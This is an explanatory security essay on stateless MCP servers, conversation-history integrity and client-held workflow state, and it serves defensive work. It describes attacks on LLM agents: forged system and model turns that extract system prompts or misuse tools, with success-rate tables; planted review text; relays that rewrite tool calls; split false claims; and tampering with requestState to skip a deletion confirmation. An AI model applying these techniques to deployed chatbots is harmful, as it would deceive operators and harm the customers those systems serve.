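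A flaw in oatpp-mcp, an MCP library for C++, made its session identifiers guessable (CVE-2025-6515). JFrog's security advisory *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025) explains that the library used the memory address of an internal object as the session identifier. Programs reuse memory addresses, so an attacker who could reach the server could predict identifiers that later clients would receive. Whereas a thief with Maria's bank cookie can act as Maria, this attacker could make the server send false responses to another person's client and so put text into the context of that person's agent. JFrog rated the severity at 6.8 out of 10.

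MCP dropped protocol sessions on July 28, 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Alexander, who wrote the proposal to remove them, argued mainly that nobody could tell what a session stood for. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop programs kept one from launch to exit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. So a server could not assume that one session meant one conversation, let alone one person's visit.

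Few servers seem to have relied on sessions. In Alexander's automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% never referred to the session identifier, and 0.5% tied login data to it. The survey counted code repositories, so it doesn't measure how many people used that 0.5%.

Authentication hardly changed. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that clients already sent an API key or access token with every request, and that it stays in the authorization header. The new version removed the session identifier, which developers could mistake for proof of login. The identifier remains in use where operators keep an old server running beside the new one for older clients that need sessions.

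### Handles that the model carries

A shop's server still has to remember what is in the basket. In the new design, the model calls a tool named `create_basket`, receives a `basket_id`, and includes this identifier, called a handle, in later calls that add an item or check out. For questions in the middle of a call, the server can also pass state to the client in a field called `requestState`.

Handles are more flexible than sessions. In Alexander's example, an agent sends several subagents to research products. They should all fill the same basket, but each needs its own browser. A shared session would make them share a browser, and separate sessions would give them separate baskets. With handles, the main agent gives every subagent the same `basket_id`, and each subagent creates its own `browser_id`. The Model Context Protocol maintainers add that a model can reason about handles and combine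 them across tools, which it could not do with an identifier hidden in a header.

The browser stores a session cookie where the model can't read it, but a handle is part of the model's context. Like a password typed into the chat, the handle ends up in stored transcripts. It also ends up in subagents' instructions and on the screen of anyone who looks at the chat. If the handle works for whoever holds it, an attacker could steal it from any of these places and use it.

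There is still a reasonable case for letting a handle confer authority, which makes it what computer scientists call a capability. The main agent could give a subagent the handle of one basket, and the subagent could fill that basket without gaining access to anything else of Maria's. Giving the subagent her access token might allow it far more access. Password-reset links and document links that work for anyone who has them work the same way.

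But a capability is only safe if it stays secret, and models are poor at protecting secrets from people who can write to their context. The main agent's software can get the same benefit more safely by keeping an access token outside the context and attaching it to the subagent's requests. The token is valid only for one basket, and the handle then only has to name that basket.

Alexander reaches the same conclusion for servers with logins and compares a handle to the identifier in a Google Docs address. Anyone may see the identifier, but Google checks who is asking before it opens the document. The current Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication and recommends the same kind of combined key as before, `<user_id>:<handle>`.

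On the web, failing to make this check is called an insecure direct object reference. A customer views a page whose address ends in `invoice=1041`, changes the number to 1042 and sees somebody else's invoice. The site checked that she had logged in but not that the invoice was hers. Random invoice numbers would make the flaw harder to exploit but would not stop somebody who found the address in an email or a log. The fix is to check ownership on every request. MCP's guidance calls the equivalent flaw state handle hijacking.

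The table compares the two designs for Maria's basket.

| Who sends Maria's `basket_id` | The handle only names the basket | The handle confers authority |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent, with her access token | The server accepts it | The server accepts it |
| Another customer, with his own token | The server refuses | The server accepts it |
| Somebody who reopens her chat after her login has expired | The server refuses | The server accepts it until the handle expires |
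| Maria's agent, but for the wrong one of her two baskets | The server accepts it | The server accepts it |

Neither design catches the mistake in the last row. On an ordinary website, code usually fills in the basket number, but here the model chooses it, and text from a stranger can influence the choice. An ownership check passes because both baskets are Maria's. Using the wrong basket may be only a nuisance, since she can look at the contents before paying. But the bank should keep taking values like the account to debit from its session record, and not give the model a handle to choose.

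Random handles protect against a model's copying errors. If the model gets one character of a long random handle wrong, the result will almost certainly match nothing, whereas a wrong digit in a sequential number may match another of Maria's orders. Alexander considers current models reliable at carrying identifiers and worries more about compaction, since a summary may leave the handle out.

A server without logins has no user to check, so its handles have to be bearer tokens. Alexander recommends giving them at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. At the rates in the OWASP example, guessing one would take about 5 × 10²¹ years, so leaks are the realistic danger.

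*Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) describes a design for servers with logins. Each handle has 128 random bits, an owner and an expiry time. The server returns the same error whether a handle doesn't exist, has expired or belongs to someone else, so callers can't find out which handles exist. Alexander wants a clear message when a handle has expired, because the model can then create a new one. A server can do both by checking ownership first and mentioning expiry only to the owner.

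Akuma's sample has only one client program, which owns every handle. If a bank copied the code unchanged, its chat application would be recorded as the owner of all its customers' handles, and the ownership check would never distinguish Maria from anyone else. The bank has to record the customer as the owner of each handle instead.

### A login link opened outside the chat

Binding a session to a person is especially hard when the login happens outside the chat. Suppose Maria talks to her bank's agent in a messaging app. The agent sends her a link, she opens it in her phone's browser and logs in, and the bank marks the chat as hers. The messaging app and the browser share no cookie, so only the link connects the chat to the login.

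Suppose a stranger starts a chat with the agent, asks to log in and forwards the login link to Maria. The page belongs to the bank, so she has little reason to be suspicious. If she logs in, the bank attaches her account to the stranger's chat.

This is session fixation again, but the usual fix of issuing a new identifier at login fails here. On a website, that fix protects the victim because the new identifier goes to the browser where she typed her password. In this case, the new rights go to the chat, which the stranger controls.

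OAuth has a related safeguard, the `state` value. The server puts a random value in the login request, stores a copy in a cookie and compares the two when the browser returns. MCP's 2025 guidance requires this of servers that send users to another service to log in. The value must work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes. Some servers had used the MCP session identifier as the `state` value, and Alexander tells them to generate a new random value instead. He also notes that the browser's return visit is not an MCP request and never carried the session header.

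The `state` check proves that the same browser began and finished the login. If Maria opens the stranger's link, her browser does both, and the check passes. The bank needs evidence that the person using the browser is also the person in the chat.

When the chat runs on the bank's own website, the bank can get that evidence from the chat's cookie, which arrives with the login request. When the agent has already identified its user and the link only connects another service, the server can instead require the browser to be logged in to the same account as the chat. If Maria opens a stranger's link, the accounts differ and the server refuses the connection.

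A first login from a messaging app has neither advantage. One solution is for the bank's page to show Maria a short code after she logs in, which she then types into the chat. The stranger can't finish without this code, which appears only on her screen. The bank's software should remove the code from the message before the model receives it. It should accept the code only once, within a few minutes, and in the chat where the link was requested. Showing the code in the chat and having Maria type it into the login page is weaker, because the stranger can forward her the code with the link.

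The stranger may still persuade Maria to read him the code, as telephone fraudsters often do. The login page can make this less likely by showing the messaging account name and start time of the chat she is about to connect. The bank should also give a chat connected this way the same low assurance level as one that began with security questions, and have her confirm any payment in the bank's own app.

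## Forged conversation history

A cookie or token can show who sent a request, but not whether the conversation sent with it really took place. Anyone who can edit that history can change what the model does next. A transcript has integrity if each turn came from the party named on it, and nobody has altered, removed or reordered any turns or added one from another conversation.

Suppose a bank's chat page keeps the history in the browser and sends it back with each message. A customer asks for a refund of a $35 overdraft fee. The agent offers the refund and says that customers can have one a year. She accepts, and the agent reports that it has paid her. Because the history is on her computer, she could change the $35 to $350 or add a turn in which the agent promises to waive all her future fees. She could also delete her acceptance and the agent's report, then accept the offer again.

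### Chatbots that trusted the browser

Many real chatbots had this weakness. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot that runs on a commercial language model. The researchers found the plugins on 10,417 sites in the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These included the sites of local governments, universities and international airports. By April 2025 the number of sites had grown to 17,474. The researchers visited 200 of the sites and found a chatbot that answered on 125 of them.

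Three of the plugins hold a connection open for the whole chat, and the history stays with the connection. The other 14 use stateless web requests, so their developers had to decide where to keep the history. Some keep it on the website's server, on the plugin company's server, or with the model provider. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 sites, keep it in the browser, which sends all or part of it back with every message.

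None of those eight checked whether the history had changed. A visitor could rewrite what the chatbot had said, and in seven could also add messages under the higher-ranked system role. Site owners had little chance of noticing because their dashboards showed the chatbot's standard greeting even when a visitor had replaced it, and left out system messages.

Kaya and colleagues tested forged messages on 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin, trying to get each one to reveal its system instructions. Asking directly worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged model turn on 55%.

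They then built their own chatbot, a sales agent for water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, an attacker tried to make it write program code, which would let strangers use the model at the site owner's expense. In another, an attacker tried to misuse a notification tool to send the company's staff a link of his choice. The table shows average success rates, with ten trials for each combination of model, instructions and role.

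| Attacker's goal | System instructions | Ordinary user message | Forged model turn | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Write code | Stay in role | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write code | Stay in role, no coding | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the tool | Stay in role | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Misuse the tool | Stay in role, no coding | 37% | 71% | 60% |

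The last column covers only OpenAI's five models, because the other providers accept just one system message. This makes forged system messages look less effective against the tool than they were, since the high averages for ordinary user messages come mainly from Google's three models, which followed them every time. On OpenAI's models, forged system messages succeeded in 30% to 60% of tool trials, compared with at most 2% for ordinary user messages. Overall, Kaya and colleagues estimate that forging the history made attacks three to eight times as effective.

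Stricter system instructions roughly halved the coding rate at each step but did not protect the tool. An instruction not to write code doesn't restrict where notifications may go. When the researchers strengthened the tool's own instructions instead, attack success fell by 40% to 75%.

The exact rates are probably out of date, because the models date from 2024 and 2025. The rates also reflect only the most effective of five wordings for each goal. The underlying problem is less likely to have gone away, because training a model to rank its sources helps only if the messages are labeled correctly.

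Some plugins put text under the wrong role even without an attacker. Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the website so that the chatbot can answer questions about it, and seven insert this text under the system role, even if it includes customer reviews. In a sample of 100 online shops, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from reviews. Placing such text under the tool role was safest, and planted instructions were up to five times as effective in other placements.

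Kaya and colleagues reported the forgery flaw to all eight developers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The developer of the most popular plugin moved the history to its server by December. Another replied that some customers' workflows depend on editing messages. Its plugin still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning when it detects them. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the study came out. In April 2025 the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 sites.

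### Server storage, codes and chains

In *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (March 2025), Microsoft advised model providers to sign conversation histories or keep them on their own servers. Kaya and colleagues give plugin developers the same two options.

Keeping the history on the server is simpler. The customer's browser sends only her new message and a conversation identifier. The bank's server checks that the conversation belongs to her, loads the earlier turns from its own database and adds the new one. She can't change turn 2 because the server never reads her copy of it. The bank still has to protect the database from anyone else who might write to it.

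If the browser has to hold the history, the server can attach a message authentication code to each turn. Write *k* for the server's secret key. The simplest version computes

*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, *text*ᵢ)

for turn *i* and checks every code when the history comes back. Changing $35 to $350 now fails, because the customer can't compute a valid code for the new text. But she can still leave out a turn, change the order or paste in a genuine turn from another chat, since every remaining turn has a valid code. The server can prevent this by covering more than the text:

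*t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, *c* ‖ *i* ‖ *role*ᵢ ‖ *text*ᵢ)

Here *c* is the conversation identifier, and ‖ joins the fields while keeping their boundaries clear. A missing turn now leaves a gap in the numbering, and a turn from another conversation has the wrong identifier.

Even this version misses some changes. Suppose the customer had asked the agent to regenerate turn 2. The first draft offered $50 by mistake, and the second, which she accepted, offered $35. Both drafts have valid codes for turn 2, so she could replace the second with the first and appear to have accepted $50.

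A hash chain catches this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find two texts with the same one. The server starts from the conversation identifier and includes each fingerprint in the next:

*h*₀ = H(*c*)
*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *role*ᵢ ‖ *text*ᵢ)

After each reply, the server signs the latest fingerprint, called the head of the chain. This one signature protects the whole conversation, whatever its length. In the refund chat, the server signs *h*₂ and then *h*₄. When the history comes back, the server recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signed head. Putting back the first draft changes *h*₂, and therefore *h*₃ and *h*₄, so the signature no longer matches.

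However, the customer can cut the transcript back to turns 1 and 2 and send it with the server's signature on *h*₂. The signature is valid because the server signed *h*₂ when the conversation was two turns long. It proves that the transcript is genuine but not that it is the latest one. The transcript the model receives shows the offer as still open, so she can accept it a second time.

| Change to the refund chat | Code over the text | Code over text, role, number and conversation | Signed chain head | History on the server |
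|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 becomes $350 at turn 2 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Not possible |
| Turn 3 removed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Not possible |
| Turns 1 and 3 swapped | Missed | Caught | Caught | Not possible |
| Turn added from another chat | Missed | Caught | Caught | Not possible |
| First draft of turn 2 put back | Missed | Missed | Caught | Not possible |
| Turns 3 and 4 cut off | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not possible |

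To catch the last change, the server has to store something about each conversation, and the latest head is enough. If it has stored *h*₄, it rejects a transcript that ends at *h*₂. The head is only 32 bytes with a common hash function, but storing it means keeping state on the server again. Other signed state that passes through the client, such as the progress of a half-finished workflow, has the same problem.

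For a bank, server storage is usually the better choice. Either way, the refund tool should check the bank's record of past refunds before paying, so that a second acceptance doesn't trigger another payment.

### Conversations that branch

Chat products often let users edit an earlier message or ask for a new answer. A simple chain can't distinguish these legitimate changes from tampering. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a transcript system that keeps every version.

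They compute one fingerprint for each question and its answer, which also covers the model's settings, any uploaded files, the time and the fingerprint of the previous question-and-answer pair. If the customer edits her question at turn 1, the system starts a new branch from that point and keeps the old one. A conversation can therefore have several branches, each ending in its own fingerprint.

The system combines these endings in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. Changing any part of the conversation changes the root. The roots of all a user's conversations form a second tree, and both the user and the server sign that tree's root.

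The two signatures make the record useful in a dispute. With message authentication codes, the bank holds the only key and could produce a valid code for any text, so a code would prove nothing to a judge. With two signatures, the bank can't deny that its agent offered the refund, and the customer can't deny that she accepted it. Xing and colleagues have such cases in mind and mention an affidavit in *United States v. Rinderknecht*, a criminal case, that cites the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of his intent.

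The design also deals with old but genuine transcripts. Each of the user's devices stores the last account root it verified and rejects updates that the server should have sent earlier. The devices also compare roots. If a server shows one history to a phone and another to a laptop, its signatures on the two roots are evidence that it did so. When the user deletes a conversation, the system replaces the conversation's root with a new fingerprint computed from the old root and the time of deletion, which preserves proof that the conversation existed.

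Users can share part of a conversation as a separate signed chain, and the recipient can check that nobody has changed the excerpt since it was signed. The user still chooses what to include, so an authentic excerpt can mislead.

The security data added 0.9% to the storage for 21 KB of text, and the cryptographic steps took at most a few milliseconds in a Python prototype. A bank would find managing keys harder, because every customer needs a signing key and the design doesn't cover replacing a stolen one.

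A bank that only wants to control payments needs much less than this. It has to know which branch is current, and it must not assume that a new branch undoes what the agent did on an old one. If the customer regenerates turn 4, for example, the agent may word its confirmation differently, but the application must not pay the refund again.

### Relays between the agent and the model

A transcript can also change between the model and the agent. To save money or get around regional restrictions, many developers send their agents' requests through a relay, a service that forwards them to a model provider. The relay has to decrypt each message to decide where to send it, so it can read and change the text even if the message is encrypted on the way in and on the way out. It could, for instance, alter a tool call after the model has produced it.

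Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that agents currently cannot check that a tool call came from the model. Filters for harmful content often miss an altered call because it can look ordinary. Luo and colleagues cite a survey of 428 relays in which nine inserted code into responses and 17 accessed credentials the researchers had planted. Of 25 popular agent applications that could work with a relay, 23 let users set one up, although this does not show how many users do.

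Their proposed defence has the provider sign a short record with every response:

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the model's tool calls. A small program beside the agent computes the same record from what it sent and received, and lets the agent act only if the records match and the signature is valid. Including the session and turn stops a relay from reusing an old signed call, and including the request stops it from pairing a genuine call with a different request.

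The function κ puts the data into a standard form because honest relays often reorder fields or change the spacing, and either change would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. For a response, κ keeps only the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, in order, and the reason the model stopped.

A relay might also remove the signature to make it look as if the provider never signs its responses. The checking program must therefore be set beforehand to require this provider's signature, and it must get the provider's public key by a route the relay doesn't control. In tests on a widely used relay, the program rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and the scheme added 0.0167% to the response time.

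The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose. If the model writes that it will pay $900 to Maria's landlord, a relay can change that sentence without invalidating the signature. The bank should therefore build its confirmation screen from the signed arguments of the payment call, not from the model's description of them. A bigger obstacle is that providers would have to adopt the scheme. According to Luo and colleagues, providers don't attach such signatures to tool calls today.

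### What model providers protect

Providers do protect one part of the conversation, the model's private reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block of reasoning has a `signature` field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer must send back unchanged. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, explains that the API uses this field to verify that Claude generated the block. The visible answer is in a separate text block without a signature, and Anthropic lets developers write Claude's earlier answers themselves.

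In 2026, Anthropic began to check some of the visible conversation too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API verifies that the system instructions, tools and messages before a reasoning block have not changed since the model produced it. If they have, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

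Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Distillers had been editing earlier turns to make Claude reveal its reasoning. As with a hash chain, a change at turn 1 invalidates a reasoning block at turn 4. But a bank can't rely on the check to protect a transcript. It doesn't cover text after the last reasoning block, and it has nothing to compare if the history contains no reasoning blocks. If a developer has chosen to remove mismatched blocks, the request still goes through with the edited history.

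The check also catches honest edits, similar to those the second plugin developer wanted to keep. Anthropic expects that existing applications will most often need changes because their developers' software does its own compaction. It now offers compaction on its own servers and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier turns.

On four of the provider's newest models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. This stops outsiders from using reasoning blocks from a leaked transcript. It doesn't stop one bank customer from using another's blocks, because a bank would normally send all its customers' chats through its own account.

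OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning it returns. It can store the whole conversation too, but the model may not have written every turn marked as its own, because developers can add up to 20 items at a time, including messages labelled as the model's. If a bank's software copied in a history from the browser, OpenAI would store any forged turns along with the genuine ones.

Google's *Interactions API* also stores the history by default, but developers can turn storage off and send the history themselves. They must then return every encrypted reasoning block unchanged, according to *Gemini가 생각 중*, Google's Korean-language guide to its models' reasoning.

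### Genuine records of false statements

An integrity check shows that text hasn't changed, but not that it was true. In Maria's first chat, her statement that she had logged in would pass every check even if she had never typed her password. A misleading payment reference from a stranger would also pass, because the tool did return it. Signing entries in an agent's long-term memory has the same limitation.

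*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) measures what eight families of defence catch across 3,249 sessions. In a typical session of 15 turns, the researchers introduced a false claim at turn 5. They put it in the stored history, in material presented as coming from a trusted source, or in a direct instruction to accept it.

The software saved a hash of the stored history after each turn and checked the history against it before the next. If the two didn't match, it restored the last clean version. The check caught all 126 changes on each of two models and raised no false alarms in 600 clean sessions. Any working hash function should achieve this, and the choice of model makes no difference, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

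In another 20 sessions, the attacker could also replace the saved fingerprint, and the check caught nothing. Computing a plain hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the database can make the fingerprint match. A message authentication code would prevent this if the bank kept the key elsewhere, but an attacker could still restore an old history with its original code.

With the check in place, responses took 11.6% longer on one model and 13.8% longer on another, exceeding the researchers' limit of 5%. The increase on the slower model was about 3.3 seconds per turn. Hashing a conversation takes microseconds, so the difference probably reflects varying response times at the model providers.

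Protecting the history hardly changed the models' behaviour in this study, because the forged history had seldom misled them. Without protection, GLM-4.5-Air accepted the false claim in 2.5% and 5.6% of turns in the two history tests. With protection, the rates were 2.7% and 4.7%, partly because the question at turn 5 repeated the claim. This doesn't contradict Kaya and colleagues, whose forged messages gave the model instructions rather than false facts.

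Defences that look for suspicious content did much worse on stored history. Four standard ones caught only 10% of the changes. They also flagged between 35% and 50% of clean sessions, because ordinary phrases such as "peer-reviewed" triggered them. Each was tested on only 20 clean sessions, so the true rates could be quite different.

Two filters that separate instructions from other content by source worked better. When the false claim was phrased as a recognizable command, the models accepted it in at most 1.2% of turns, and neither filter flagged a harmless message. But when the researchers rephrased the claim as a plain statement of fact, one model accepted it in 49.5% of turns with one filter and 47.7% with the other, compared with 48.6% without a filter.

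In 120 sessions, the researchers split a false claim across several messages, in pieces that were harmless on their own, or supported it with forged reasoning. No check flagged any of these sessions either. The forged reasoning never persuaded the models, but split claims did, and more often when there were more pieces. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the claim in 19.5% of turns with three pieces and 34.1% with ten.

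## State handed to the client and returned

Besides the conversation, the client sometimes holds the server's record of an unfinished task, called client-held workflow state. When the server pauses a task because it needs an answer, it sends the client a record of where it stopped and keeps nothing itself. The client later returns the record with the answer, and the server continues from there. Tampering with this record can be more dangerous than forging a chat message, because a model may ignore a forged message, but ordinary code continues from whatever step the record specifies.

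### Hidden fields and stolen keys

Web forms have carried state like this since the 1990s. A hidden field is part of a form that the browser sends back but doesn't display, and many early online shops kept an item's price in one. A customer could save the page, change $499 to $4.99 and submit it, and the shop's software would charge the lower price. In February 2000, the security company Internet Security Systems reported this flaw in eleven shopping-cart programs. The fix is to send only the item number and look up the price on the server.

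Some data, such as the answers on a half-completed form, has no second copy on the server. ASP.NET, Microsoft's 2002 framework for building websites, keeps such data in a hidden field called ViewState. By default, the server attaches a message authentication code, which it computes with a secret called the machine key. Developers could turn off this protection until 2014, when Microsoft removed the option. The server converts ViewState back into live program objects, so an attacker who can forge it may be able to run code on the server.

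This makes the machine key worth stealing. SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, runs on ASP.NET. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), attackers were trying to break into SharePoint servers run by organizations themselves as early as July 7, 2025, and some of those who succeeded copied the machine keys. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups and a third group, based in China, that began installing ransomware on July 18. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, noted that Microsoft didn't release its update for SharePoint 2016 until July 22.

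The updates closed the original holes, but a thief can still use a copied key to forge requests that a fully patched server trusts, as ComplexDiscovery's *SharePoint attackers are stealing the keys* explains. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, therefore tells administrators in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) to replace the keys, install the update, replace the keys again and restart the web server. If they replaced the keys only before the update, an attacker could use the same hole to copy the new ones. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in July 2026, during further attacks on SharePoint, CISA again advised replacing keys.

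The authentication codes worked correctly in these attacks, but the attackers had already obtained the key. A valid code proves only that whoever made the packet had the key.

### A question in the middle of a tool call

MCP adopted client-held state in July 2026, in the same release that removed sessions. Tools often need something from the user before they can finish, such as a confirmation or a missing detail. In earlier versions, the server asked for it over a connection that it held open. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026) describes why this worked badly for large services. These run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which sends each request to any available copy, so the user's answer could reach a different copy from the one that asked.

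Operators could connect all the copies to a shared database, which was expensive for a tool that otherwise stored nothing. They could also send all of a client's requests to the same copy, but then the task was lost if that copy crashed. Either way, a copy had to keep the task in memory while it waited, and the user might take days to answer or never answer. Some services didn't ask users such questions at all. In Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase says its stateless server could not easily support them before, but can now ask users to confirm a query that would delete data.

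The new method, called multi round-trip requests, works like this:

1. The client, for example Maria's general-purpose assistant, calls a tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more input. Its reply ends the request and can contain questions, a string named `requestState`, or both.
3. The client gets the answers, usually from the user.
4. The client makes the original call again with the same arguments, the answers and an exact copy of `requestState`.
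5. Any copy of the server can now finish the task or ask another question.

In Roth and McCaffrey's example, a user wants to mark bug 4522 as resolved. The server asks for the type of resolution. It doesn't need `requestState` yet, because the client will send the bug number again. The user picks "Duplicate", so the server asks which bug this one duplicates and puts "Duplicate" into `requestState`, since each new call carries only the latest answers. When the user replies with 4301, the server has everything it needs.

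### "Delete 3 files?"

Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), which introduced the method in May, has a sample in which a server asks "Delete 3 files?" and attaches this `requestState`:

`eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=`

The string looks secret, but it is only base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. Anyone can decode it:

`{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`

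*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) uses the same example to show the danger. A malicious client could change the step to 2 and replace the three files with one it chose. The server would then skip the question and delete that file as if the user had agreed.

The sample in the final Model Context Protocol specification instead has the placeholder "AEAD-protected blob". AEAD is encryption that hides data and makes any change to it detectable. The specification's official page, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, requires servers to treat every returned `requestState` as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect its integrity and reject any state that fails the check. The server may omit this protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request.

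Suppose Maria's assistant asks a file service to empty her `drafts` folder, and the service finds the files `a`, `b` and `c`. It makes sense to put the list in the packet, because a fourth file might appear before she answers, and she will have agreed to delete only three.

If the service adds a message authentication code, the client can no longer change the names, skip to step 2 or invent a packet. But anyone who got a copy of a genuine packet, such as another customer who found it in a log, could still use it. To prevent this, the service includes Maria's identity in the data the code covers and checks that it matches the identity in the access token that comes with the answer.

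Maria's own assistant could still return the packet next month, when `a` might be the name of a file she needs. A short expiry time prevents that.

The assistant could also attach the packet to a different call before it expires. The packet lists file names, but the folder is in the call's arguments. If the assistant changed `drafts` to `contracts`, the service would delete any files named `a`, `b` and `c` from the wrong folder. The service can catch this by including a hash of the original request and comparing it with the new one. Write *s* for the state and *k* for the service's key. The packet is now

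*m* = (*s*, *principal*, *expiry*, H(*method* ‖ *tool* ‖ *arguments*))
`requestState` = *m* ‖ MAC(*k*, *m*)

Until a packet expires, the same client can still send it twice with the same request. This usually makes no difference if the request deletes files, but it does if the request redeems a gift card. When a packet must work only once, the specification requires the server to enforce this itself, so the server must remember which packets it has accepted.

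The specification requires servers to protect the state's integrity ("must") but only recommends that they include the principal, the expiry and the hash ("should"). Roth and McCaffrey's proposal had almost the opposite emphasis, requiring servers to tie user-specific state to the user but merely recommending encryption where tampering was a concern. A bank should treat all of these protections as compulsory, since leaving out any one of them permits one of the misuses above.

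### What the packet cannot prove

None of these protections covers Maria's answer, which the client sends in a separate field. A compromised assistant could send "yes" without showing her the question. For convenience, the sample client in the official Python guide, Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, also answers without showing anyone the question. Its code returns a fixed region when the server requests a location for a new database.

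A protected packet therefore shows what the server asked, but not that a person agreed. This may be acceptable for the file service, because Maria chose the assistant and gave it a token that lets it delete her files. For a payment, the bank should ask her in its own app, where the assistant can't answer for her.

The server can also defeat its own protection by recording a step in the packet before it has happened. In an example from Model Context Protocol's TypeScript guide, *input_required*, a tool asks for confirmation before wiping a cache and then asks which part to wipe. The server adds `confirmed` to the packet only after the user has confirmed. If it included `confirmed` with the first question, the client could return the packet without an answer, and every check would pass because the server had written `confirmed` itself.

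### What the official toolkits protect

Most developers will rely on MCP's official toolkits for these checks, and the toolkits differ considerably.

The Python toolkit's standard server encrypts and authenticates every packet by default. Each packet lasts ten minutes and works only for the same user, tool and arguments. The ten minutes restart with each question, so they limit how long Maria can take to answer one question, not the whole task. If any check fails, the client receives the message "Invalid or expired requestState", and the server records the actual reason only in its log. Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the reference page for this code, shows that the server also rejects packets dated in the future, which Leong's enforcement code failed to do in a test.

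The toolkit also ties each answer to the exact wording of the question, at least when the toolkit sends the question. If the operator rewords the question while a user is deciding, the server asks again. This is sensible, but it can fail if a bank includes a live exchange rate in the question. The wording then changes every time, so the server never accepts an answer, and the client stops after ten rounds by default.

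By default, the server creates a random key when it starts and keeps it only in memory. A single copy of the server can read its own packets until it restarts, but other copies can't read them. According to the Python guide, this is the most common reason packets are rejected. Operators who run several copies have to give them all the same key.

The TypeScript toolkit leaves packets unprotected unless the developer turns on a helper, documented in Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*. By default, the helper's packets also last ten minutes. The helper authenticates the packet but doesn't encrypt it, so the client can still read the file names. It also doesn't tie the packet to a user or request unless the developer writes a function to do so. The sample function uses the request type and the client program's identifier. Two people with the same assistant may share that identifier,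 and every tool call is the same type of request. If the file service copied this function, another user of the assistant could use Maria's packet, and her own assistant could still switch folders. The function should include the user's identity, the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

The Python toolkit can have a similar weakness. If the software that checks access tokens doesn't pass on the user's identity, the toolkit ties packets only to the client program. If a separate proxy handles logins, the toolkit may not tie packets to anyone unless the developer supplies an identity.

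Model Context Protocol's PHP helper, *RequestStateCodec*, also authenticates packets without encrypting them. The protocol's C# guide, *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, predates the final release and uses plain text such as `step-2`. This is harmless in the guide's example, which asks for a name and an age, but would be unsafe in a payment tool.

*Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, Model Context Protocol's guide for developers updating TypeScript servers, presents `requestState` as the replacement for data that servers used to store for each session. `requestState` can hold the progress of one tool call, but a customer's daily limit or an employee's role should stay in the session record, where the server can change it at any time.

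### Carrying the state or storing it

The server can also keep the state in a database and give the client only a reference to it. In Körbächer's example, the packet then contains just `{"ref":"pending:7f3a9c21"}`. The two designs have different drawbacks.

| | State in the packet | State on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Several copies of the server | Any copy with the key can continue | Every copy needs access to the database |
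| Cancelling a paused task | Wait for the packet to expire, or replace the key | Delete the entry |
| Size | The client sends everything again with each answer | The client sends a short reference |
| Secrecy | Needs encryption | The client never receives the data |
| Copies in logs | May contain the data | Contain only the reference |
| Accepting a packet once | Needs a separate record on the server | Mark the entry as used |

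For small tools, passing the state through the client is usually better. Roth and McCaffrey expect the vast majority of MCP tools to keep no state of their own, and a weather service has little reason to run a database to ask which city the user means. They recommend storing the state on the server for tools that do a lot of work before asking a question or that continue working while they wait.

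MCP forbids clients to interpret `requestState`, but Körbächer warns that they may still save it in logs, records of tool calls or stored conversations. Expiry prevents anyone from using an old packet to resume the task, but it doesn't hide the packet's contents. If the server authenticated the packet without encrypting it, the file names stay readable for as long as the log exists. Encryption protects them only while the key stays secret.

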